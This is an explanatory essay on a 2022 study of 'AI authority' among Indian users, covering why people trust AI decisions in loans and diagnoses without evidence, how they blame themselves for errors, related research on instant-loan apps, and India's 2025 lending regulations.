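# "Because AI is 100% right and safe": a study of AI authority and trust among Indian users

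## What the researchers asked, and what they meant by AI authority

AI authority is AI's power to influence the actions of people who accept that power as legitimate without adequate evidence of what the system can do. Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, after interviewing 32 people in India and surveying 459. All five authors did the study for Google Research and presented it at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. Most survey respondents (79.2%) were willing to accept an AI's decision. The researchers traced AI's authority to four sources and described four attitudes that went with it: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. These attitudes left users exposed when a system failed.

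Most earlier research on how people respond to AI took place in the United States and Europe, among people who tended to be sceptical of it, so much of that work looked for ways to raise acceptance. In India, many people already saw AI as a sign of progress and a route to a better life, and trying to raise acceptance there could do harm. If a bank counts every accepted recommendation as a success, it can't tell whether the recommendations were any good, especially where customers accept nearly all of them. Kapania and colleagues therefore urged developers to reconsider how they measure success and to calibrate the authority that AI already had.

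Researchers still cite the study. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a paper on how AI models respond when users disagree with them, credits it with finding that users in India often treat AI judgements as correct and safe whatever the stakes. That summary is close to the study's title, which is a poor guide to the study. The quoted phrase in the title doesn't appear in the body of the study, so there is no reason to think an interviewee said it. The study's concept of AI authority is more careful than the title suggests, and it has a history.

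### From Weber to Bitcoin to AI

The sociologist Max Weber described authority as power that people regard as legitimate, so that it works without coercion or the threat of violence. A driver who pulls over because a police officer is entitled to ask is responding to authority, unlike someone who hands a wallet to a robber. Authority in this sense doesn't require competence, since a subject can accept a king's commands without having any opinion of his judgment.

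Lustig and Nardi (2015), in *Algorithmic Authority*, applied Weber's idea to software. They defined algorithmic authority as the legitimate power of algorithms to direct what people do and to affect which information people take to be true. The writer Clay Shirky had already used the phrase more narrowly, for the decision to treat the output of an automatic process, such as Google's ranking of web pages, as authoritative even though no person vouches for it. Lustig and Nardi added the direction of action. But they also defined algorithmic authority, in the same paper, as a kind of *trust* that people place in algorithms in preference to human authority. Such power doesn't require trust, since a borrower may submit to a lender's algorithm without trusting it. Later work, including the Indian study, has the same ambiguity.

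Their evidence came from users of Bitcoin, a currency that runs on software without a government or bank in charge. They collected 510 survey responses on two online forums in October 2013 and interviewed 22 people, all men, the following spring. These users preferred the algorithm to institutions they thought untrustworthy, but they did not trust it blindly. Most interviewees often spent two or three hours a day reading about Bitcoin or talking with other users, partly to learn whom they could trust. When an update split the shared record of transactions into two versions, the operators of the large mining pools (groups that combine their computing power to process transactions) agreed in a chat room to deliberately overpower the network and repair it, and the community considered this legitimate. After the exchange MtGox collapsed in February 2014, with about $480 million of bitcoins missing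 according to its owners, interviewees said the exchange should have had more human oversight.

The Indian study kept the core of Weber's idea of authority and added the condition that people grant the power without adequate evidence of what the system can do. Suppose two patients follow an app's reading of their heart trace. One does so because her hospital has published the app's error rate, which is lower than the local clinic's. The other does so because the app uses AI, and he believes AI does not make mistakes. Only the second case is an example of AI authority, though both patients took the same action and both may have been right to take it. The second patient would have no reason to stop following the app if it became less accurate. The definition depends on why people accept a decision, so an accurate system can have AI authority as easily as an inaccurate one.

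This difference in grounds is also why "AI" is a better word here than "algorithm". Bitcoin's users had in mind a particular algorithm whose open code a knowledgeable person could inspect, and some of them said they would move to another currency if Bitcoin became centralised. A loan applicant usually can't read the lender's code and encounters only the idea of AI, with whatever hopes come with it. "Algorithm" is also a very broad term, which psychologists have used for any statistical formula that makes a forecast. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled two decades of experiments on consumers and found that responses varied systematically with what researchers called the technology, with robots drawing more negative responses than AI assistants or algorithms.

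### Calibrated trust, aversion and appreciation

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is. If an app reads nine out of ten heart traces correctly, a calibrated user expects about one reading in ten to be wrong and wants a second opinion when an error would be dangerous. Overreliance means acting on a system's output more than its reliability warrants. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system that is better than the alternative. To correct either mistake, they need information about how often the system fails.

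*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence of too little trust. In its first experiment, participants played admissions officers forecasting how well business students would do. Some first saw a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's estimates or their own would decide a cash bonus. Across five studies, people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. This pattern, called algorithm aversion, arose because people lost confidence in a model faster than in a person after the same mistake.

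Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to follow advice more closely when it seems to come from an algorithm than from a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found it among lay people estimating quantities in a picture or forecasting the popularity of songs. The effect was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, whose reluctance to take the advice made their forecasts less accurate. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that people who show appreciation often have little or no insight into how the algorithm works, and that unreflective appreciation can become overreliance, where people follow a recommendation against their own better judgement. Confidence without much evidence is therefore not unique to India, but the Indian study examines it in decisions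 about loans and diagnoses rather than guesses about songs.

Later work has partly reconciled the two tendencies. An analysis of 163 studies, described in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), concluded that people prefer AI only when they think that it is more capable than humans at a task and that the task needs no personal treatment. People resisted AI in medical diagnosis, among other areas, which makes its ready acceptance in Indian healthcare more surprising. The scepticism that formed the background to the Indian study was also weaker than the phrase "algorithm aversion" suggests. Across 76,142 participants, Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation against AI, and close to zero in the most recent years. The analysis that MIT describes found people warmer towards physical robots than towards intangible algorithms, but Zehnle and colleagues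 found that robots were the least welcome form of AI.

Research on aversion to AI and appreciation of it mostly compares AI with a human alternative. Someone can prefer an AI on good evidence, or prefer a human doctor and still obey an AI, so measuring aversion or appreciation does not show whether AI authority is present. To find that out, researchers have to ask people for their reasons.

### AI aspiration in India

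The immediate background to the study is an earlier Google Research paper led by Nithya Sambasivan, one of the study's co-authors. In that paper, *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other experts, all with at least ten years' experience working with marginalised communities or on social justice. They also examined news coverage, policy documents and AI systems in use. One of their three main findings was "unquestioning AI aspiration", their term for how the state, the media and lawmakers treated AI as a route to national progress, and how institutions adopted it for high-stakes decisions, often too early. A high-stakes decision is one that may have far-reaching consequences for a person's future, such as one about a diagnosis, a loan or a job.

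Several of the experts described fervent rhetoric about automation alongside systems that performed poorly. The Delhi police's facial recognition service reportedly had very low accuracy and failed to tell boys from girls. Police still used facial recognition to help arrest more than a thousand protesters in Delhi in early 2020, and the official defence was that the software was neutral: "This is a software. It does not see faith." Sambasivan and colleagues already used the phrase "algorithmic authority" for the credence AI gained from being associated with qualities such as neutrality.

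Few people could test such claims. Researchers and civil society groups struggled to get the datasets and documentation behind public systems. A journalist among the interviewees said the Indian technology press had mostly covered the business of technology and did not ask the state or companies hard questions. This is consistent with a 2019 international survey, cited in the paper, in which Indians ranked first in rating AI as exciting, futuristic and mostly good for society.

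All this evidence comes from experts whose work brings them into contact with harm. They describe the institutions around AI well, but their account of what an ordinary user thinks when an app turns down a loan is second-hand. The 2022 study asked users directly. It shares an author and an employer with the earlier paper, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams would be.

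### The interviews

The researchers interviewed 32 adults in India's largest cities (tier 1) and the next largest (tier 2). Half had been online for two years or less. The interviews were by video, in Hindi, Tamil or English, and lasted 75 to 90 minutes.

Much of each interview was about imagined AI systems. The researchers used four scenarios, which combined a domain, either health or finance, with a role for the AI, either decision support, where the AI recommends and the user chooses, or decision-making, where the AI decides about the user.

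| | Decision support | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|
| **Health** | A hospital finder | A diagnosis from an ECG, the trace of the heart's electrical activity |
| **Finance** | A financial adviser | A loan assessment |

The difference between the columns matters for the concept of AI authority. A user can ignore the hospital finder and go elsewhere, so following it is a form of reliance. An applicant refused by the loan system has no such choice. Accepting the refusal means regarding the system as entitled to decide, which is much closer to what Weber meant by authority, though it can be hard for an observer to distinguish from resignation.

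The loan scenario also resembled real lending apps in India. Sambasivan and colleagues had described apps that assessed people with little credit history using their text messages, calls and social networks. On popular apps, phoning one's parents daily, having more than 58 contacts stored or playing car-racing games counted as signs of good credit. Few borrowers would guess these criteria, and even fewer could check whether they predicted repayment.

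The researchers interviewed 32 people, which is enough to identify reasons people give but not to establish how common those reasons are. The sample was also narrow, since they interviewed only people who had heard of AI, and only in cities, at a time when about half of India's population had no internet access. The paper's text and its table of participants give conflicting counts, with 17 men and 15 women in one and 15 men and 17 women in the other.

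Google's part in the study is a more serious concern. Some participants came from the company's own database of people willing to take part in research, and they may well like technology, or Google, more than their neighbours do. The researchers also told every participant who they were. This was honest, but it meant that people were giving their opinion of AI to employees of a company that builds it, and politeness would make their answers more favourable. These pressures affect how warmly people spoke more than the particular reasons they gave, since even a polite interviewee would still have had to get those reasons from somewhere.

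The loan assessor and the ECG reader in the scenarios were also imaginary, so no participant could have evidence of how well they worked. The scenarios therefore partly guaranteed that any trust would be "without adequate evidence", as the definition requires. A participant who would accept an imaginary diagnosis might stop trusting a real app after its first wrong reading. In the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, too, people who had not seen the model perform were more willing to bet on it than those who had.

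## Where the authority comes from

The interviewees had no evidence about the imaginary systems. Kapania and colleagues found that they judged them instead on the basis of bad experiences with officials, hopeful talk about AI, good experiences with older technology, and a lack of alternatives. The researchers argue that none of these shows whether a given system works. That is mostly right, but some of them are good reasons to use an AI, even though they are not reasons to think it accurate.

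### Officials who take bribes

Interviewees described bribes, long queues, and officials who favoured acquaintances or judged applicants by their appearance. They reasoned that software would not take bribes or favour relatives, so its decisions would be fairer. One participant reported that middlemen took 15 to 20% of a loan. On the 10 lakh (1 million) rupees in the study's loan scenario, that is 150,000 to 200,000 rupees, which the borrower would still have to repay with interest.

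An AI that makes many mistakes can still be a better deal than a middleman. Suppose a shopkeeper with good credit expects to earn 500,000 rupees from a loan after repaying it. If she pays a middleman, she is sure to get the loan but keeps only 300,000 to 350,000 rupees of that gain. If she applies to an AI that takes no cut but wrongly refuses a fraction *p* of good applicants, her expected gain is (1 − *p*) × 500,000 rupees. This is more than she would keep with a middleman who takes 15% of the loan if *p* is below 30%, or with one who takes 20% if *p* is below 40%. She can therefore reasonably prefer the AI even if it wrongly refuses a quarter of good applicants.

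The AI may still turn away some good applicants. Her preference also depends on the sums involved. If she expected to earn a million rupees from the loan, the AI would be the better choice only if it refused fewer than 15 to 20% of good applicants, and nobody has told her whether it does.

Concluding that software is fair because it cannot take a bribe also ignores the people behind it. If a lender trains a model on the past decisions of officers who favoured certain applicants, the model will tend to favour the same kind of applicant. An app that can't see a borrower's clothes can still read her messages and count her contacts, as did the lending apps Sambasivan and colleagues described. The bank that employed the corrupt clerk also chooses the software and decides who may appeal.

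Some interviewees regarded human supervision of AI as "interference". Designers usually offer human review as a safeguard, and some evidence suggests that the public elsewhere sees it that way. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) reports a survey in which people who thought clinicians could tell AI-generated content from human content also rated automated decisions as fairer and more helpful. The paper treats this ability as a proxy for human oversight, but it is a weak one, since a doctor could be good at spotting AI-written text without ever checking a diagnosis.

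If the clerk who asked for the bribe also supervises the software, "interference" is a fair description. The interviewees objected to particular people with something to gain, so a reviewer from outside the branch who doesn't know the applicant would partly address their complaint. Removing human review altogether would stop the clerk from selling approvals but also leave nobody to correct the software.

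Distrust of people doesn't always lead to trust in machines. For *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, Lee and Rich (2021) recruited 187 Black and white respondents online in the United States and measured how much they mistrusted healthcare providers' treatment of their ethnic group. A week later, each respondent read a story in which either an AI or a physician examined photographs of their skin for cancer. On a seven-point scale of trustworthiness, people with low mistrust rated the physician 5.78 and the AI 4.98. People with high mistrust rated the physician 5.01 and the AI 4.66, a difference that was not statistically significant.

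Kapania and colleagues cite this as evidence that people with high mistrust found the two "equally untrustworthy". But both scores are above the midpoint of the scale, so on average these respondents mildly trusted both. The result also doesn't establish that they trusted both equally, because the high-mistrust group had only about 90 people and the data are compatible with a gap as large as the one in the low-mistrust group. The respondents who mistrusted doctors most did rate the AI no higher than other respondents did, whereas in the Indian interviews distrust of officials went together with confidence in AI.

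Lee and Rich also interviewed 21 people, whose answers suggest a reason for the difference. Six, all Black, said without being prompted that they worried AI would be biased, and asked, for example, how accurate it was on dark skin. Another six, half Black and half white, thought that AI could not be biased. Three of the six contrasted it with prejudiced doctors, much as the Indian interviewees contrasted it with corrupt officials. This reasoning is not unique to India, but people seem to abandon it once they have heard of machines working poorly for people like themselves.

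*Where is this coming from?* (2026) studied AI that gives information about pregnancy and birth, and found that participants' mistrust of hospitals shaped what they demanded of the AI. They described unequal treatment of Black and Brown patients, and some feared that their data would reach child protective services. The study concluded that such a system needs strong privacy and several ways to verify its answers. These participants saw the AI as part of the hospital, while the Indian interviewees saw it as a way to bypass the clerk. Which view is correct depends on who controls the system, which people using a bank's app rarely know.

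### Hopeful talk and misleading comparisons

Many interviewees shared the government's hopes for AI. They associated danger with killer robots, which seemed too remote to worry about, and inferred that the AI they might actually use was safe. This inference overlooks ordinary failures, such as missing an irregular heartbeat or refusing a loan to someone who would repay it. Taking killer robots more seriously would not help people learn how often a loan app makes such errors.

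Interviewees also likened AI to an ECG machine or an ATM. An ATM follows fixed rules, and a customer who asks for 2,000 rupees can count the notes. An ECG machine only takes a measurement, while an AI that interprets the ECG compares the trace with patterns it learned from earlier patients and estimates which illness, if any, the new patient has. Two such systems can reach different diagnoses from the same accurate trace. The study's scenario had an AI diagnosing from an ECG, which may have made interviewees more likely to confuse the AI with the ECG machine.

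The belief that machines don't make mistakes still turns up in later studies. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed people in Bangalore conversations with two medical chatbots that recommended different treatments for the same illness. One participant wondered why one chatbot explained itself, and preferred the other: "If it is a technology, it will not say wrong things." Both chatbots were technology and their advice conflicted, so this belief couldn't help the participant choose between them.

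India's community health workers, known as ASHAs, are often the first people a rural family consults. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of communication training for ASHAs in Rajasthan, reviews earlier research in which ASHAs knew little about AI but often treated its output as infallible. When researchers added simple visual explanations to an AI's diagnoses, ASHAs widely misread the explanations. Such explanations may not be enough to correct someone who thinks of the system as a measuring instrument.

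### Trust carried over from maps, friends and doctors

One participant trusted AI with a medical diagnosis because digital maps had proved reliable. Another trusted it with financial advice because net banking worked. A company that makes good maps probably employs competent engineers and tests its products, which is weak evidence that its medical software works well too. So the claim that the sources of AI authority provide no evidence about its performance is a little too strong in these cases.

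Some errors are much easier to notice than others. A driver whose map is wrong finds out within minutes, but a patient with a wrong diagnosis may not find out for years, or ever. A net banking customer can check that a transfer arrived. Financial advice is harder to check because it relies on a forecast, and one bad year doesn't prove that the advice was bad. The participants had gained their confidence from uses like maps and net banking, where errors are easy to see, and then applied it to medical and financial advice.

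Users also extended their trust in friends and familiar companies to AI. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) tested a similar effect with 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan. The researchers mocked up WhatsApp conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions in one of four voices: it gave plain information, cited what most local ASHAs did, told of a fellow ASHA's experience, or spoke for the Health Department. The medical content was the same in each voice. To test trust, the researchers made half of the answers wrong and asked the women whether they would follow them.

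On questions with clear answers, the ASHAs followed 90% of the wrong advice when it came in the voice of a fellow ASHA, and 9.1% when it came from the Health Department. Each figure is based on only about 15 decisions, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance. The women also liked the fellow-ASHA version best, so a developer who chose a design by user preference would have picked the one that spread the most errors.

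Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the ASHAs may have been reasonable, since they were applying the trust they had in their colleagues to a chatbot that imitated one. It would have been sensible to listen to a real colleague describing her own experience. On this reading, the chatbot's authority came mostly from resembling a colleague rather than from being an AI.

The Health Department result also suggests that government backing doesn't always make people trust AI, since it made these women more inclined to pause and check the advice. They could check it against the department's guidelines, which they had been trained in. A loan applicant who hears a minister praise AI has no comparable guidelines to check it against.

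Familiarity with local doctors' prescribing can also count against an AI that follows clinical guidelines. In the first half of the study by Raghunath and colleagues, 100 adults at a large institutional campus in Bangalore read conversations about a cold, a child's diarrhoea and a tension headache. One chatbot gave the treatment in clinical guidelines, such as rest and fluids for the cold. The other gave what many Indian doctors prescribe, such as antibiotics, which do nothing against a cold virus. The chatbot that prescribed like a local doctor was preferred by 54%. The paper's abstract describes this as a majority rejecting the guideline advice, but it is not statistically distinguishable from an even split. The figure was 72% among people who had not gone beyond grade 12 and 36% among graduates.

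These participants compared AI's advice with their own experience rather than simply deferring to it. One called the guideline chatbot "useless" because they would need to see another doctor afterwards. But their experience was a poor standard, since doctors in India widely overprescribe the drugs in question. Many participants also wanted AI to behave like their doctor, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people welcome it as an escape from human institutions. Perhaps people who doubt officials' honesty still trust the treatment doctors give them.

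In the second half of the study, the guideline chatbot added a sentence on why the familiar treatment was unsuitable, and 85% of another 100 people preferred it. The researchers didn't add an explanation to the bad advice, so some participants may have responded more to being given a reason than to how good the reason was. One said the explanation was useful because it showed the chatbot was "educated".

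### Nowhere else to go

Interviewees described villages without a qualified doctor, consultation fees of 300 to 400 rupees and limited office hours. An AI would be cheap and available at any hour, so they concluded that it was better than nothing.

Whether that is true depends on what the person would otherwise have done. If a man with chest pain lives in a village with no doctor and would otherwise have stayed at home, even a mediocre ECG app could help him, since a correct warning might send him to hospital. If he would otherwise have travelled to the nearest town for care, he could die if the app wrongly shows that his heart is fine and he stays at home. The app's error rate is the same in both cases, so to find out whether it does more good than harm, its developers would also need to know how many users would have sought care without it and how many would not.

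People with few alternatives have the strongest reason to use an AI, but they are often the least able to find out when it is wrong. A patient in a village with no doctor may have only the app, without the second opinion that a patient in a large city could get from a doctor.

Lack of choice explains why people use AI better than it explains why they treat it as an authority. Someone who consults an app because the clinic is closed may stop using it as soon as the clinic opens, and may never have thought its advice should be final.

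### Is the optimism reasonable?

In her book *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024), Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, rejects the idea that poor people trust machines because they don't know any better. She calls people in poorer countries "rational optimists" in *A Tech-Optimist Global South*. In her account, they see AI as a new tool against problems they face daily, including corruption, poverty and joblessness, and only people with comfortable lives are in a position to despair of it.

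Arora argued on the Global Development Institute's podcast that people are optimistic because of their constraints, not despite them. She gave the example of Afghan women, who are barred from education and public life and gain real freedom from being online. She also described young people from Kenya to Bangladesh who made a living selling pickles to emigrants on TikTok. She answered the charge of naivety by pointing out that women in poorer countries suffer disproportionately from the harms of technology and so can hardly be unaware of them.

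Arora largely agrees with Kapania and colleagues that the optimism comes from institutions that have failed people and from a shortage of other options. Kapania and colleagues could answer that in Arora's best examples, people can see for themselves whether the technology works, as a pickle seller can see whether the pickles sell. Arora also cites an AI forecast of the monsoon, up to 30 days ahead, that helped 38 million Indian farmers decide what to plant and when. Those farmers will learn over a few seasons whether to rely on it. But if an app refuses a borrower because she has too few contacts, she learns only that she was refused, so she may never recognise that she was harmed.

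Arora could reply that people may be more hard-headed about their own money or health than about imaginary systems. There is some support for this in the Bangalore study, where participants readily dismissed a chatbot they thought useless, though they too were reading about invented patients. Arora has also worked with Google, on protecting women from AI-generated sexual images, so both sides of this argument have ties to the industry.

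Her case strongly defends people who would rather deal with an AI than with a corrupt official, but it gives them no reason to believe a particular diagnosis. Anuradha Ganapathy, a researcher in Manchester who draws on Arora's work, accepts that digital systems have done grave damage to vulnerable people. She blames technological determinism, the belief that technology's course is inevitable, and solutionism, the belief that social problems have technical fixes, rather than hope. An interviewee can hope that AI will reduce bribery without holding either belief, but one who concludes that an AI lender needs no human check is much closer to solutionism.

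## What happens when the system is wrong

Kapania and colleagues described four attitudes toward AI: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. Each affects what a person does after the system makes a bad decision. Someone with faith in AI may not notice the error, and someone who does notice may blame another person or themselves, or feel too grateful to complain.

### The four attitudes

Interviewees thought AI was 90 to 99% accurate, and most often said 95%. They also believed it had nothing to gain by cheating them. Even for a real system, a single accuracy figure can mislead. If one user in twenty has heart disease, an ECG app that tells everyone they are healthy is 95% accurate and misses every case.

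Someone who believes an AI is 95% accurate should still expect five wrong decisions in every hundred. But when interviewees considered a wrong decision, they tended to blame the programmer, the hospital or their own choice rather than the AI, especially in decision support. A patient who follows an AI's recommendation to a bad hospital did choose it, but from the options the AI gave her, and she may have had no other way to compare them.

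Interviewees blamed the programmer or the hospital for the AI's errors but excused the AI itself. Blaming the programmer or the hospital is reasonable, because accountability is the duty of those who build or deploy a system to explain its decisions and answer for its harms. But the programmer's mistake is also a reason to trust the AI less. A tired doctor's slip may never happen again, but if a programmer's mistake caused one wrong diagnosis, the same software may misdiagnose the next patient too.

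Self-blame was clearest in the loan scenario, where interviewees assumed that a refusal meant something was wrong with their documents. That is often a sensible guess, and the applicant can act on it by correcting the documents and applying again. But if the documents were fine, she will waste her time and may be refused again.

Interviewees were also grateful for the convenience and independence AI gave them. They felt indebted, which made them more willing to share personal data. A borrower already pays for the service through interest, but if she also feels she owes the lender gratitude, she may hand over her messages and contacts without asking why the lender needs them.

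Some interviewees said they would apply their own judgement to the AI's advice, and some hesitated to rely on it in an emergency, when a mistake could do immediate harm. But using their own judgement does little to help people whose applications the AI has already refused.

### Why users question neither competence nor intent

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. In this model, trust depends on how the truster judges the other party's ability (having the skills for the task), integrity (keeping to principles the truster accepts) and benevolence (wishing the truster well, apart from any profit motive). People revise these judgements when they see how their trust turned out.

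An AI's mistake should lower a user's opinion of its ability, but it may not if the user blames something or someone else. An applicant who blames her documents doesn't think the AI made a mistake, and a patient who blames the programmer knows there was a mistake but doesn't count it against the AI. Neither has a reason to doubt the AI's integrity, because interviewees judged integrity largely by comparing AI with corrupt officials, and a wrong refusal involves no bribe. Users who are grateful to the AI also see it as benevolent, particularly if it helped when nobody else would.

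The lender that runs the AI has its own interests, even though the software doesn't wish anyone well or ill. For example, the lender can set the AI to refuse more borderline applicants because it loses more from a bad loan than it earns from a good one. An applicant may be right that the software gains nothing by refusing her but still overlook the lender's reasons for setting it that way.

### How many refusals are wrong

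Suppose 700 of 1,000 loan applicants are eligible, and the AI makes the wrong decision for 5% of eligible applicants and 5% of ineligible ones. It refuses 35 eligible applicants and 285 ineligible ones, so about one in nine of its 320 refusals is wrong. The first row of the table shows this case, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Eligible applicants | Error rate | Eligible people refused | Ineligible people refused | Share of refusals that are wrong |
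|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 of 1,000 | 5% | 35 | 285 | 11% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 20% | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |

If the AI is 95% accurate, an eligible applicant has a 5% chance of being refused. The chance that a refused applicant was eligible is higher, at 11% in the first case and about a third if the error rate is 20% or if nearly everyone who applies is eligible. A refused applicant who confuses the two may think there is only a 5% chance that the AI was wrong about her.

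It is therefore risky for refused applicants to blame themselves, even if they are right to believe the system is 95% accurate. Most refused applicants in the first case are ineligible, but a complaint can be worth making even when it will probably fail. The shopkeeper described earlier expected to earn 500,000 rupees from a loan. If complaining reliably reversed wrong refusals, a one-in-nine chance of success would be worth about 55,000 rupees to her.

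If a loan applicant who was wrongly rejected blames her documents, she is unlikely to complain. She may not try another lender either, because she expects the same documents to fail there. The developer then gets no feedback about the mistake.

The lender is unlikely to discover the mistake from its own records. In the first case, the AI also approves 15 ineligible people, and the lender will find out about many of them when they fail to repay. But it never learns that the 35 eligible people it refused would have repaid. If it trains its next model only on the loans it made, that model can't learn from those 35 mistakes. Without complaints, the lender is under little pressure to look for them, and a company that treats trust as a measure of success may assume that people who don't complain are satisfied.

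### Borrowers on real loan apps

The imaginary scenarios could not show how people behave after a real refusal or harm. For *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*, Ramesh, Wang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 29 financially stressed people in India who had used instant-loan apps like those Sambasivan and colleagues described. All had lost much of their income during the pandemic.

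Borrowers had good reasons to like the apps. Banks asked for guarantors and for certificates that several borrowers didn't have, while one woman received money from an app within five minutes. The apps also spared people the humiliation of asking relatives for money. A local moneylender had charged one borrower 500 rupees in interest on a one-month loan of 2,000 rupees and harassed them for repayment. An app later gave the same borrower three months to repay and charged 300 rupees in interest.

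But apps often took 20 to 25% of the loan in fees before paying it out, and then charged interest of 15 to 35%. Someone who borrowed 10,000 rupees could receive as little as 7,500 and still owe the full 10,000 plus interest. One of Kapania and colleagues' interviewees said middlemen took 15 to 20%, a smaller share than the apps' fees, though small loans cost more to administer for each rupee lent. One borrower defended the high fees, saying they helped the company pay its staff.

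Many apps also requested access to photos, contacts and location. Several borrowers were uneasy about this, but they saw agreeing as proof of honesty, since someone who meant to repay had nothing to fear. One compared it to pledging gold for a loan: "digitally we have to pledge all our information." The comparison is misleading because a lender returns the gold when the borrower repays but can keep a copy of her contacts.

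Some lenders used this information to harass borrowers over debts as small as 2,000 rupees. They sent one borrower's photo and loan details to friends and family. That borrower lost friends and a job, and attempted suicide. Ramesh and colleagues found that their interviewees knew about such risks, yet very few criticised the platforms. Several were delighted to take part in the study because they hoped it would convey their thanks to the loan companies.

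Borrowers blamed themselves rather than the apps. One woman was confident that she was creditworthy, but when an app refused her without explanation, she said, "Maybe I made some mistake while typing." Borrowers were often ashamed of such experiences and less likely to tell their peers, which made it harder to find out that the same thing had happened to others.

These interviews show gratitude and self-blame among people with real money at stake, but they are not fully independent confirmation of the earlier findings. Nithya Sambasivan co-wrote both studies, the recruitment agency DoWell found participants for both, and both had ties to Google Research. Azhagu Meena S P, who also co-wrote the study by Kapania and colleagues, helped with the interviews.

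It is also unclear how much of this behaviour was due to AI. Borrowers saw repayment as a moral duty, and in some cases a religious one, as they might have with a human lender. The harassment came from debt collectors, not from errors in a model. People whose relatives had refused to help might have been grateful to anyone who lent them money. One borrower did give a reason specific to automated decisions, saying that the app ignored caste, religion and skin colour, so "we cannot find fault with the app."

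The same borrower also talked about digitally lightening their dark skin in case the app worked less well on it. The woman who got her money in five minutes used her husband's phone for a later loan because she suspected that the app's limits depended on gender. Both looked for workarounds instead of complaining, because a workaround could get them money that day and a complaint might annoy the only lender willing to help.

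### Can users learn to catch the errors?

Researchers have proposed several remedies, including stating an AI's limits early, explaining its decisions, teaching people how it works, telling realistic stories about present harms, and having users audit it. Most depend on users to notice mistakes and act on them.

An early warning can reach people before they rely on a system. It should give the figure they need, which for a refused applicant is the share of refusals that are wrong. Ramesh and colleagues recommend regularly correcting users' expectations, because people who had benefited from the apps became attached to them. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that warnings could also put people off too much, and a borrower who goes back to a harsher moneylender because of a warning may be worse off.

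Explanations can help when people can check them. If a lender says it refused an applicant because her income was below 15,000 rupees a month, she can compare that figure with her payslips. If it says only that her documents were unsatisfactory, it will reinforce her self-blame, whether or not the statement is true. People may also like an explanation without checking it, as some may have done in the Bangalore study, so developers should test whether explanations help people spot wrong decisions.

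Teaching people that an AI learns from past cases could correct the belief that it works like an ECG machine. Stories about eligible people whom an app refused would prepare users better than stories about killer robots. But knowing the risks is most useful to people who have other options. Borrowers on loan apps already knew about harassment and suicides, and they kept borrowing because they needed the money.

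In a user audit, the people affected by a system look for its errors and report them. The audit fails if they don't suspect any errors. Each of the 35 wrongly refused applicants sees only her own refusal. If most of them blame their documents, the audit will receive few reports and make the AI look better than it is.

Ramesh and colleagues suggest anonymous online spaces where borrowers can share bad experiences without shame. One precedent they cite is Turkopticon, a site where people who do small online jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk review those who hire them. Such a space might help even borrowers who blame themselves. If two applicants with similar incomes learn that the app approved one and refused the other, they may begin to suspect an error that neither would have suspected alone.

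A lender could also look for wrong refusals by making small loans to a random tenth of the people its AI refuses. In the first case in the table, it would lend to 32 people, of whom three or four would be eligible. With an error rate of 20%, it would lend to 38, of whom 14 would be eligible. With enough loans, the lender could tell these cases apart from the repayments, even if nobody complained. But it would lose money on many of the ineligible borrowers, so it is unlikely to do this unless a regulator requires it.

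### What Indian lenders must do even if nobody complains

The Reserve Bank of India (2025), the country's central bank, consolidated its rules for loan apps in May 2025, citing concerns including exorbitant interest rates, privacy breaches and unethical debt collection. That November, it reorganised its regulations into separate directions for each type of lender.

The directions on credit facilities from the Reserve Bank of India (2025) now cover registered non-bank lenders, and several of them address problems that borrowers described to Ramesh and colleagues:

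- Lenders must make sure that their apps do not access contact lists, call logs or files on a borrower's phone.
- They remain fully liable for what their agents do.
- They may not raise a credit limit unless the borrower explicitly asks.
- They must give borrowers at least one day to cancel a loan without penalty, though they may keep a reasonable processing fee.
- If an app works with several lenders, it must show every matching offer and name the lenders that did not match, which makes it easier to look elsewhere.

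Lenders must also disclose the full cost of a loan before the borrower agrees to it. The conduct directions of the Reserve Bank of India (2025) require them to combine interest and all other charges into one annual percentage rate. In the bank's example, a two-year loan of 20,000 rupees at 15% interest with 400 rupees in fees has an annual percentage rate of 17.07%. If the lender took a quarter of the loan in fees, as some of the apps did, the rate would be about 46%. The lender may still charge that much, but it can't advertise the loan as costing 15%.

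From 1 January 2027, new debt collection rules will also prohibit lenders from using threats, abuse and harassment on social media, according to *No threats, abuses or social media harassment* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *RBI curbs coercive loan recovery practices* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the rules forbid debt collectors to humiliate a borrower's relatives, friends or co-workers. Borrowers don't need to know how an AI works to have these protections, but fake apps and unregistered lenders may ignore them.

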